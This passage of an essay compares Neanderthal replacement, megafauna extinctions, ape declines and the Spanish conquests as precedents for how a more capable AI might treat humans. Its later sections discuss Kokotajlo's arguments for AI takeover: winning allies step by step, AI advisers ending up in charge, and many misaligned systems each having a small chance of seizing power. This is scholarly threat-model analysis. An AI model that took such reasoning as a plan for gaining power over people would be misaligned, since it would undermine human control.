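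Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) compared the habitats that suited Neanderthals and sapiens in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*. According to ScienceAlert, the best Neanderthal areas were less well connected to each other than the best sapiens areas. Burke calls networks of groups a "safety net", because a group in trouble can get news, partners and temporary access to land from its neighbours. According to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026), a study led by the University of Cantabria also concluded that connections between groups helped Neanderthals survive changes in climate, and that the expansion of sapiens contributed to their disappearance.

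The Belgian and French Neanderthals, however, seem to have been fairly well connected. Their networks may still have been worse than those of sapiens, but poor connections cannot easily explain why this population vanished.

### Interbreeding, and whether it counts as survival

Neanderthals and Denisovans both have living descendants. Neanderthals account for 1–2% of the ancestry of people outside Africa, and Denisovans for 3–6% of the ancestry of Papuans and some island South-East Asians, according to the review *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins* (2026). The two groups also interbred with each other, and geneticists have sequenced the genome of a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

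Researchers can date interbreeding between Neanderthals and sapiens because a child inherits long stretches of DNA from each parent, and these stretches get shorter with each later generation. Long Neanderthal stretches in an ancient skeleton therefore point to a recent Neanderthal ancestor. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) cites two recent estimates of when most of the interbreeding that affected sapiens took place: 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, and 49,000 to 45,000 years ago.

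Could interbreeding have absorbed the Neanderthals completely? Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, imagine small numbers of sapiens repeatedly joining Neanderthal groups. If newcomers replace a fraction *x* of the breeding adults each time, the Neanderthal share of the group's genes after *j* rounds is

(1 − *x*)ʲ

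If sapiens newcomers replace 5% of the adults once a century, the Neanderthal share falls to about half a per cent after 10,300 years. The sapiens population only has to be so much larger that it can keep supplying newcomers; its members don't need to be fitter, cleverer or more violent.

This is the gentlest explanation, but the genetic evidence fits it badly. If sapiens kept joining Neanderthal groups, late Neanderthals should have had many recent sapiens ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for signs of them in ten genomes and found none. Recent mixing should have left several stretches of sapiens DNA longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic length, but the longest candidate measured 0.41. Geneticists now have such data for 16 Neanderthals from the last 10,000 years or so of the species, and none shows recent sapiens ancestry. The sapiens ancestry that Neanderthals do carry,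 about 3%, comes from much earlier interbreeding.

By contrast, all 13 sapiens genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA. Four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. One possible reason for the difference is that the children of mixed couples usually grew up among sapiens. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also mention bias in the choice of mates, differences in population size and lower fitness among the children. Or Neanderthals may have been so widespread that only a few of their groups mixed with sapiens.

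Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that some late Neanderthal genomes seem to conflict with their model, and suggest that these came from isolated groups that the mixing had not reached. That explanation was reasonable when there were only a few such genomes, but it is harder to accept now that there are more, at least for north-western Europe. Absorption may have played a larger part elsewhere.

How reassuring the interbreeding is depends on what one wants to survive. There is far more Neanderthal DNA now than when Neanderthals were alive. If about 6.5 billion people outside Africa each have 1.5% Neanderthal ancestry, together they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as roughly 100 million Neanderthals would, whereas estimates of the Neanderthal population in its own time range from 5,000 to 70,000. But no Neanderthal communities remain, nor any languages or customs that anyone can identify as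 theirs. As a distinct people, they don't meet even the first grade of coexistence set out earlier. The individuals who had children with sapiens did better, because they have descendants today, though those descendants are sapiens.

### The evidence for violence

There is hardly any direct evidence that sapiens killed Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* states that proposals of direct confrontation "have not been substantiated". The best-known possible victim is a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq with a wound to one rib. Some archaeologists attribute the wound to a light throwing spear, a weapon they associate with sapiens. But another Neanderthal or an accident could also have caused it, and the bone had begun to heal before he died.

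Humans of some kind certainly ate Neanderthals at Goyet in Belgium. The Neanderthals whose DNA Bossoms Mesa and colleagues recovered were women or adolescent girls and young boys. None were close relatives, and chemical traces in the bones suggest that they came from outside the area. This looks a lot like an attack on outsiders, but if Homo sapiens had not yet reached Belgium, the attackers were other Neanderthals.

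Feldman, the biologist who worked on two of the models, said in Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that "presumably there was a lot of violence". He may well be right, since later humans have often been violent, and a few dozen skeletons spread over thousands of years could easily show no trace of most of the killing. But he is inferring this from how people behave in general. Neanderthals were also very few and spread over a huge area, and the demographic study *Living on the edge* (2019) concluded that at such low densities violence or disease could explain the loss of local groups but not of the whole species.

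A very small disadvantage could have had the same result as a war. Suppose the sapiens population grew 2% faster than the Neanderthal population in each generation, a difference nobody alive at the time would have noticed. Over 280 generations, the ratio of sapiens to Neanderthals would have risen about 250-fold.

### The evidence for a gap in intelligence

Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of sapiens. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) cites growing evidence that Neanderthals had varied diets, complex technology and symbolic behaviour. This makes it harder to believe that sapiens simply outclassed them. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, however. Neanderthal skulls were longer and lower, and the two species differed in some genes that affect the brain, but nobody knows what difference this made to how they thought.

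The history of encounters between sapiens and Neanderthals doesn't suggest a large gap in intelligence either. Sapiens lived in the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, and Kolodny and Feldman think the two species may have overlapped there for tens of thousands of years. Those sapiens lineages died out, while Neanderthals survived for about another 60,000 years. Several of the first sapiens groups in Europe also left few or no descendants among people living today.

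Neanderthal populations also replaced one another. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) traces most late European Neanderthals to a single expansion from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, before sapiens had settled in Europe. This expansion replaced much of the earlier genetic variety. Evidently, one human population could replace another across a continent without belonging to a more intelligent species.

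Sapiens may still have had an important mental advantage. Slightly better memory for distant allies or slightly richer language might have produced the wider networks and better culture that some of the models require. But a larger population and a longer tradition could also have produced them. In Gilpin and colleagues' model, one species goes extinct even though both have identical minds.

Researchers are confident that sapiens replaced the Neanderthals, but not about why. Sapiens probably contributed, because the Neanderthals disappeared so soon after sapiens arrived and climate alone explains the loss poorly. But researchers can reproduce the outcome in models with a cultural lead for sapiens, with steady migration and luck, or with bad luck in a small Neanderthal population. The Neanderthals are therefore a weak precedent for a superintelligence setting out to destroy its rivals, but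 a better one for displacement. That precedent is rather discouraging, because they may have lost a continent to competitors who were hardly any cleverer and had no plan to take it.

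## What human dominance has done to other animals

The fate of other animals is better evidence than the fate of the Neanderthals for what happens across a wide gap in intelligence. People are certainly much cleverer than mammoths and gorillas, but nobody knows whether *Homo sapiens* was any cleverer than the Neanderthals. Other animals also provide far more evidence, because people have settled nearly all the world's habitable land and met thousands of species.

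### The disappearance of the largest animals

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more that lived in roughly the last 130,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, including the elephants, most of the rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. Mammoths and giant ground sloths were among those that died out, but very few mammals weighing under 10 kg did.

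Most of Australia's large animals disappeared between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Losses in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and Madagascar's large animals lasted until about 1,000 years ago. The timing roughly follows the spread of people, but the climate was changing too, so researchers have looked for ways to separate the two causes.

One way to test whether climate caused the extinctions of large animals is to look at earlier ice ages. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many violent swings in climate, and disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age. Another way is to compare regions. If climate was responsible, the worst losses should be where it changed most, but California and the South American pampas had fairly stable climates and still lost many species. Sandom, Faurby and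 colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, made the first such comparison worldwide using country-level data, and found that the severity of extinction was strongly associated with human history.

Researchers can also date the declines more precisely using the spores of fungi that grow on dung. The spores settle in lake mud, and fewer spores mean fewer large plant-eaters. In Australia the spores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little. In eastern North America they declined before the sudden cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. The evidence from a few sites is less clear, including one in Brazil where the decline coincided with a wetter period. Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause, though they acknowledge that this remains controversial.

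Hunting could have caused the extinction of large animals even where they had coexisted with people for a very long time, as they sometimes did. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, an analysis of 659 fossil dates, estimates that the animals vanished about 13,500 years after people arrived. Hunting can exterminate a slow-breeding species without any dramatic slaughter. If a population would grow by 2% a year when left alone, and hunters kill 3% of it each year, it shrinks by 1% a year. Someone who hunted for 25 years would see numbers fall by about a fifth, and might put it down to bad luck. After 500 years only one animal in 150 would be left. The same hunting would hardly affect rabbits, because they breed much faster.

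Elsewhere the animals seem to have vanished before people arrived, but people could still have caused the extinction. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, published in 2026, simulates an extinction caused by hunters, after which researchers find 30 dated traces of people and 30 of the animals. The last animal typically appears to have died 30 years before the first human arrived. The first settlers were few and left little behind, so the oldest site that researchers find typically dates from almost 500 years after people arrived. The animals stayed common until near the end, so their latest known trace dates from only about 60 years before they died out.

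The moa of New Zealand died out more recently, so their extinction is much better dated. The largest of these flightless birds weighed over 200 kg. According to *Vital evidence*, Polynesians settled the islands in the mid to late 13th century, and the moa had gone from the North Island by the mid-15th century and from the South Island soon afterwards. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* suggests that the settlers either brought no chickens or soon lost them, because large wild animals were so easy to hunt. The settlers also cleared much of the forest. They wiped out the moa in about two centuries, without metal tools or guns.

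### The great apes today

Apes are humanity's closest living relatives and among the cleverest other animals. Most of their populations are falling.

| Ape | Estimated number | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Growing |
| Grauer's gorilla | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60% in 20 years |
| Western gorilla | A few hundred thousand | Falling |
| Chimpanzee | Roughly 170,000 to 300,000 | Falling |
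| Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans | 11,694 and 716 | Down nearly 20% |
| Bornean orangutan | Roughly 100,000 | Falling |

The figures for western gorillas, chimpanzees and Bornean orangutans are old and rough. Apes are hard to count in dense forest. For example, *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* cites an estimate of 1,908 chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, with a range of 923 to 6,121. The mountain gorilla figure comes from censuses in 2015 and 2018. Early results from a newer count show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

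All three orangutan species are critically endangered (Mongabay, *Orangutan Day*, 2026). A government survey that ended in 2023 found that Sumatra's orangutan population had declined (Xinhua, *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges*, 2026). Indonesia's deputy forestry minister blamed the decline on broken-up forest and natural disasters, including the floods and landslides of late 2025 (Gunawan, *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says*, 2026). But those floods came after the survey, so they cannot explain the decline it found, and current numbers are probably lower still. The floods killed at least 7% of Tapanuli orangutans (Reuters, *Deadly Indonesia floods wiped out at least 7% of rare orangutan population*, 2026), or about 50 animals if there were 716. Businesses are still breaking up the forest where the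 rest live, and smoke from forest and peat fires is harming orangutans on Borneo (Hanung, *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk*, 2026).

### A larger total and a smaller share

Another measure of human dominance is the combined weight of the world's mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of the total and livestock and pets at 59%. Wild mammals make up the remaining 5%, more than half of it in the sea. All wild land mammals together weigh about as much as the world's dogs.

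Land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, and mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, because people have used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to produce far more food. The weight of wild mammals fell by roughly 85%, although in principle they could have kept everything they had while humans took all the growth. The starting figure is very uncertain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns, but a higher one would make the loss bigger. Even a ninefold increase in the total therefore doesn't guarantee that the weaker party keeps what it started with.

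Counting extinct species can miss much of the damage. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, although only about 2% of their species have died out.

### How much of the harm people intended

Hunters intend to kill individual animals, but they rarely have a reason to exterminate a species they eat. Prehistoric hunters left no record of their aims, but they surely didn't set out to exterminate mammoths. Large-scale hunting continues today. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. That is more than half the estimated weight of all mammals in the region's forests in 2000, and probably more than the animals can replace.

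Habitat loss is even less intentional. Livestock farming takes up over a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and pasture covers 70% of the deforested part of the Amazon, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. A rancher who clears forest wants grass for his cattle. He would still get it if the monkeys living there moved safely elsewhere, but they usually have nowhere to go.

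Introduced species can do harm that nobody foresaw. People brought dingoes to Australia, and thylacines (striped, dog-like marsupials), Tasmanian devils and a flightless hen disappeared from the mainland at about the same time. All three survived in Tasmania, which the dingoes never reached. The timing does not prove that dingoes were responsible, because the human population was changing too.

People have also exterminated some animals on purpose. Tasmania's government paid bounties for dead thylacines from 1888 to 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. People ran similar campaigns against wolves across Europe and North America. The targets were mostly predators that threatened people or their livestock, which is as close as wild animals come to being rivals. Deliberate extermination explains only a small part of the total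 loss, and most of the harm came from people who wanted food or land and either did not notice the damage or did not care enough to stop.

### Which animals have done well

Intelligence has done little to protect animals from humans. Chimpanzees and elephants are endangered, while cattle, chickens and rats are thriving, at least in numbers. How a species fits in with what people want has mattered more.

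The animals with the largest populations are those that people find useful. Cattle alone make up 38% of all mammal weight, although their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. But people decide where cattle live, which ones breed and when they die. Cattle can live for about 20 years, but farmers slaughter most beef cattle before the age of three. Chickens on intensive meat farms live for about six weeks. These species have reached the first grade of coexistence, which is survival, but on terms that many people would consider worse than extinction.

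Dogs have done better because people value their company as well as their work. There may be nearly a billion of them, many without owners. But even affection can harm the weaker party when the stronger one controls what it becomes. Breeders have reshaped dogs to suit human tastes, and some pugs have such flat faces that they struggle to breathe.

Useful animals are also at risk from inventions that replace them, as horses were. Some studies estimate that growing meat from cells could free up to 99% of the land now used for meat production. If cell-grown meat replaced farmed meat, farmers would have little reason to keep today's billion or more cattle. Wild animals might get some of the land back, unless people found another use for it.

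Other species have survived because they live in places where people want little. Woolly mammoths survived in the far north of Siberia and North America for thousands of years after they disappeared from most of their range. But remoteness protects a species only until people arrive or find something there worth taking.

Rats and cockroaches survive constant attempts to kill them because they are small, breed fast and live almost everywhere. Some larger animals also do well around people. Ten species, four of them deer, make up about 40% of the weight of wild land mammals, and wild boar have benefited from the removal of wolves, according to Scientific American. But with enough effort, people can remove even hardy species. Conservationists have cleared the island of South Georgia of rats, and New Zealand aims to do the same nationwide by 2050. Both efforts are meant to protect native birds,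 which shows that concern for one weak species can be fatal to another.

Finally, some animals have recovered because people decided to tolerate them. Since the 1960s, wolf numbers in Europe have grown about 19-fold, and beaver and bison numbers more than 160-fold, all from very low starting points. Protection helps in poorer regions too. In the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, the average weight of mammals at each site has fallen by 77%, but *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* finds that the sites with the most mammal weight remaining are in protected areas. These recoveries show that a dominant species can come to care about weaker ones as it grows richer and learns more. But they came after most of the largest animals had gone extinct, and about 47% of the surviving mammal species weighing over 10 kg are threatened.

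### What it takes to save the mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas have had legal protection since 1925, when a national park was created in part of their range. A World Bank document notes that the park's purpose was to protect great apes. But the population in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, fell from 275 in 1971 to 254 in 1981. People were clearing the forest, and gorillas were dying in snares that poachers had set for antelope. Some poachers also killed adults so they could sell the infants.

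*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) examines what reversed the decline. Some groups were used to people, and rangers eventually guarded each one all day while vets treated its sick and injured. These groups grew by 4.1% a year between 1967 and 2008, enough to double in 17 years. The other groups, which had only ordinary patrols, shrank by 0.7% a year, enough to halve in a century. Veterinary treatment could explain up to 40% of the difference, and better protection against poachers probably explains most of the rest. Differences in food did not seem to matter.

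Even for ordinary patrols, the parks had more than 50 staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. Across the gorillas' 450 square kilometres, at least 225 people looked after about 400 gorillas. They removed more than 1,500 snares a year, but this was not enough to make a population grow without the extra guards and vets. Robbins and colleagues warn that spending money on one species unavoidably leaves less for others, so few animals are likely to get similar treatment.

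People's affection for gorillas pays for much of this through tourism. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited the gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought its park service about $8 million. Before the COVID pandemic, gorilla tourism supplied 60% of the Uganda Wildlife Authority's revenue, according to CMS, the United Nations convention on migratory species. Rwanda gives a tenth of the park's tourism revenue to nearby villages because guards and walls alone were not stopping the poaching, the conservationist Bill Weber explains in the South China Morning Post's *How a community approach to gorilla conservation benefits apes and humans*. The gorillas therefore depend on both the tourists and the neighbours who gain from keeping them alive. If the tourists stopped coming, the neighbours would have less reason to put up with the gorillas.

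Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas, show what can happen with less protection. They live in eastern Congo, where war, mining and farming have destroyed many populations, though some have held steady in forests that local communities manage. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) gives them a recovery score of 15%, where 100% would mean healthy populations throughout their natural range. Mountain gorillas score only 25%, and according to the assessment, their gains could quickly be reversed if protection stopped. Their populations also have little room to grow, because dense farmland surrounds their two patches of forest. Emanuel (2026), in *A park famed for rare gorillas gears up to fight Ebola*, describes rangers in Congo screening visitors for Ebola as armed violence increases. The gorillas can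 do nothing about the outbreak or the war, and their survival depends on people keeping the rangers at work.

### Whether humans and apes are a single case

People who worry about AI often cite human dominance over chimpanzees as a warning. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that this is only one example. Among other animals, the most intelligent species doesn't generally control the rest. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but they don't control what happens to leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post suggests that humans dominate because they differ from other animals in kind, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would differ from humans in a similar way.

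Several readers replied that only humans had crossed the threshold that matters, though they disagreed about what it was. Some thought it was culture, since a person raised by chimpanzees would have little more power than a chimpanzee. Others suggested cooperation in very large groups, or weapons that kill from a distance. Any of these would explain why chimpanzees, which have little or none of them, don't dominate leopards. But if dominance depends on crossing such a threshold, the more intelligent species doesn't always win.

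The writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The extinctions suggest a much earlier date. People with stone tools had wiped out most of Australia's large animals by 40,000 years ago, which no group of chimpanzees has come close to doing. Chapman's wider point that large brains alone did not make humans powerful still holds, because humans had large brains long before they caused such extinctions.

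Another reader brought up the *Hawk–Dove game*, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious fighting. A Hawk always fights for a prize worth *V*, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk or shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs it *C*. If injury costs more than the prize is worth, the population settles at a mixture in which the share of Hawks is

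V / C

In the Hawk-Dove game, if the prize is worth 10 points and an injury loses 40, a quarter of the animals end up as Hawks, which fight rather than retreat. If an injury loses 10 points or fewer, they all do. The game assumes evenly matched opponents, so it is only a rough guide to meetings between species. Still, it suggests why chimpanzees and leopards, which can badly hurt each other, often leave each other alone. A gorilla can kill an unarmed man, but it is little danger to a company that wants its forest, so fear of injury no longer restrains the stronger side.

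The single-case objection is therefore strongest against the claim that greater intelligence always brings dominance. It is weaker against claims about how a dominant species behaves, because humans from different cultures have met large animals on several continents and hundreds of islands at different times, and the largest species usually suffered most. These cases are not fully independent, since humans had the same basic needs each time. A dominant species that did not need meat or farmland might have affected other animals very differently.

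## What happened when unequal human societies met

Unlike wild animals, weaker human societies could bargain with the people taking their land, buy weapons from them and recruit allies. A few did this well enough to stay independent. Their history is therefore a better guide than the animal record to what a weaker party can achieve by its own efforts. It is a worse guide to the effects of a gap in intelligence, because both sides were equally intelligent and differed instead in weapons, numbers, organisation, immunity to disease and knowledge of the wider world.

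### What writers on AI take from the conquistadors

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He gives three examples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean. Each usually had no more than about a thousand European soldiers.

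Kokotajlo claims that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knows very little about its target and is divided by infighting. It needs only slightly better technology and cunning than its enemies. He concludes that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than some people think. He adds that he is not a historian and that his historical cases prove nothing about AI.

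A much longer catalogue of precedents, published in January 2026, pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with past disasters that followed a similar pattern. Under unequal power it lists the same three conquests, along with the British settlement of Australia, the Scramble for Africa and many others. Its claim is broader than Kokotajlo's: when a more capable and better organised party arrives, it typically remakes the place to suit itself, and the original inhabitants lose their say in what happens.

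Kokotajlo claims that something can happen, so one clear case is enough evidence. The catalogue's claim is about what tends to happen, which a collection of disasters can't establish because it leaves out the societies that escaped.

Albuquerque is a useful example for Kokotajlo because he had neither plague nor civil war to help him, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. But Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he says that by 1513 Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the region's trade. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so Portugal's competitors could still trade through the Red Sea. He also never tried to conquer the empires behind the ports. Kokotajlo's broader argument therefore depends mostly on Mexico and Peru.

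### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, some fifteen horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Its leading people, the Mexica, ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest in November.

By his own account, Cortés soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Kokotajlo accepts this, but the historian Camilla Townsend doubts it in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Cortés was in Mexico illegally and needed to look as if he had been in control for a long time. Townsend thinks he probably seized Moctezuma only in the spring of 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. He defeated that force and recruited its survivors, but war broke out in Tenochtitlan while he was away. He lost two thirds of his men when he fled the city on 30 June, according to the American Historical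 Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*.

Cortés came back the next year with an army made up mostly of Indigenous allies. Navarrete (2021), in *¿Qué tipo de guerra fue la llamada conquista?*, estimates that more than 100,000 people fought on the winning side, only about 1,000 of them Spanish, against about 50,000 Mexica and their few remaining allies. Kokotajlo's wider ranges allow for the defenders having outnumbered the attackers, but he also puts the Spaniards at around 1% of their own side. The Spaniards relied on Mesoamerican hosts and allies for all their food in 25 of the war's 28 months, and Navarrete doubts that Cortés could really command the people he depended on.

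Historians have moved a long way towards this view. Matthew Restall's influential book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues, according to Publishers Weekly's review, that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. Some of the allies kept fighting beside the Spaniards for decades. In 1560 the rulers of Huejotzingo reminded the Spanish king that "we never abandoned or left them" and listed campaigns as far away as Guatemala, according to a passage from Restall's book reproduced in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012).

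Many local people helped the Spaniards take over their country. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards first and joined them afterwards. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a dominant Mesoamerican city usually taxed the others but did not try to run their politics, religion or economy. The Tlaxcaltecs had good reason to expect the same from a new overlord. They could not have known from experience that Spain was starting to build an empire that controlled its subjects much more directly.

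Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed without allies, but argues that technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcaltec villages before Tlaxcala made peace. His men were nearly invincible on open ground, and he recorded the first death in his company only several weeks into the campaign of 1521. Ships mattered even more, because they could keep bringing reinforcements. By April 1521, ships had helped Cortés assemble just over 900 Spaniards, 86 of them on horseback, and 18 guns. Many allies left after the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards. In Cortés's account, they came back after another ship had brought powder and crossbows.

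Townsend finds little evidence that the Mexica ever took the Spaniards for gods, a story that spread decades later. Moctezuma had kept watch on the sea since 1517 and sent painters to record how many men, horses and boats the Spaniards had. She argues that he let Cortés into the capital because a long and bloody battle outside it would have shown his subjects that he was weak. But he knew nothing of Spain, while Europeans were already reading printed reports about the Americas. In July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels.

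Nobody has settled how much each cause contributed. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes newer histories that reject popular explanations based on technology and disease. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo observes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Townsend's and Restall's explanations are compatible, however. The allies made up most of the army, and they had reason to join the Spaniards because of the advantage the Spaniards brought.

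If so, the winning side was probably the stronger one, and a small group within it ended up in power. Cortés's victory therefore does not show that 1% of the power can defeat the other 99%. Kokotajlo moved towards this reading in the talk, where he describes a takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He had already suggested in the original essay that an AI takeover might look like a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

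### Peru, from 1532

Pizarro had only 168 men when he marched into the Inca empire in 1532, but he arrived at a very good time. An epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, and two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, had fought a civil war over the throne, which Atahualpa had just won. In November Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, mostly unarmed. Pizarro's men ambushed them, killed perhaps 2,000 and captured Atahualpa without losing a man.

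Pizarro may have copied the idea of seizing the ruler from Cortés. By then, Spaniards had spent forty years learning what worked when they first met unfamiliar peoples, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. Kokotajlo considers this experience a large part of the conquistadors' cunning. Although the Spaniards knew little about the particular empires they attacked, they knew a good deal about conquest, so his four conditions need an amendment.

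Pizarro had Atahualpa killed in 1533 and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from many of the peoples the Incas had ruled. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) describes towns that welcomed the Spaniards, expecting them to drive out Atahualpa's soldiers. The Cañari and the Chachapoya had suffered harsh reprisals from Atahualpa and became especially loyal allies. Even an Inca prince, Manco, at first helped the Spaniards against Atahualpa's generals.

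Manco changed sides in 1536 and besieged Cuzco with a huge army. According to HistoryNet, 196 Spaniards and about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies were inside. Manco's forces also attacked Lima that year, and the science writer Heather Pringle reports that skeletons from nearby cemeteries suggest Andeans fought for the Spaniards there too. By then the Incas had learned to dig traps for horses, flood the ground and choose battlefields that riders could not reach. They destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but took neither Cuzco nor Lima. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

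Both conquests were slower than they can seem. Each empire lost its capital within about two and a half years, but the Spaniards took forty years to eliminate the last Inca state and the rest of the century to conquer what is now Mexico. They could seize the centre quickly because both empires were so centralised. Peoples without a capital or an emperor often held out much longer.

The allies fared better than the defeated, but not as well as they had hoped. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. The Cañari and Chachapoya in Cuzco paid no tribute, but they had to serve as guards and messengers for the Spanish authorities. None of these peoples became Spain's partners, and each had helped to destroy the only local power that could have counterbalanced Spain.

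### How many people died

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates to estimate the population of the Americas in 1492. Their central figure is 60.5 million, and the middle half of their results runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. Over the next century the population fell by about 90%, to roughly 6 million. That is an average decline of 2.3% a year, although people died in waves.

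Population estimates from before the Spanish conquest are very uncertain. They range from under 3 million to over 52 million for Mexico, and from 4 to 44 million for the Inca lands. Mexico's first full census dates from 1568, almost fifty years after Cortés landed. But even if the starting population was much lower, the proportion lost would still be catastrophic.

Koch and colleagues attribute the loss to European epidemics. War, forced labour, hunger and the break-up of communities made the diseases deadlier and recovery slower. The Spaniards did not intend the epidemics. They generally wanted the inhabitants alive because they lived off the inhabitants' labour and tribute, which gave them what Olson calls an encompassing interest in their subjects, but nine in ten still died. A ruler's self-interest could not protect people from a danger the ruler did not understand and could not control.

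Critics, including Matthew Barnett, told Kokotajlo that disease also explained the conquests themselves. He added a caveat that his claim might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Withdrawing it completely seems to go too far. In Mexico, smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, so it may not have decided the war, but it made lasting resistance much harder. In tropical Africa, the worst diseases killed Europeans instead, and Europeans held little beyond the coast for almost four hundred years, despite having better guns for most of that time.

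### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés because he won. After Kokotajlo's talk, someone asked him about conquistadors who failed. He replied that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that the region had no other empires on the scale of the Aztecs and Incas.

Europeans also failed elsewhere. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory around 1600 and stayed independent until the 1880s. In 1570 the Spaniards sent a Virginian convert called Paquiquineo back to his homeland as interpreter for a Jesuit mission. After the mission's boats had left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans in the new settlement. The New York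 Review of Books reports that King Philip II then cancelled further exploration of that coast. The Portuguese lost Francisco de Almeida, Albuquerque's predecessor, and some sixty of his men to Khoikhoi herders near the Cape of Good Hope in 1510, and Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

Failed expeditions do not refute the claim that a small force can conquer an empire, but they matter a great deal for estimating how likely it is to succeed. Suppose twenty small expeditions each had an independent 10% chance of conquering an empire. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%, even though each leader would probably fail. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because if many misaligned systems each had a small chance of taking over, one success would be enough.

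### Other endings

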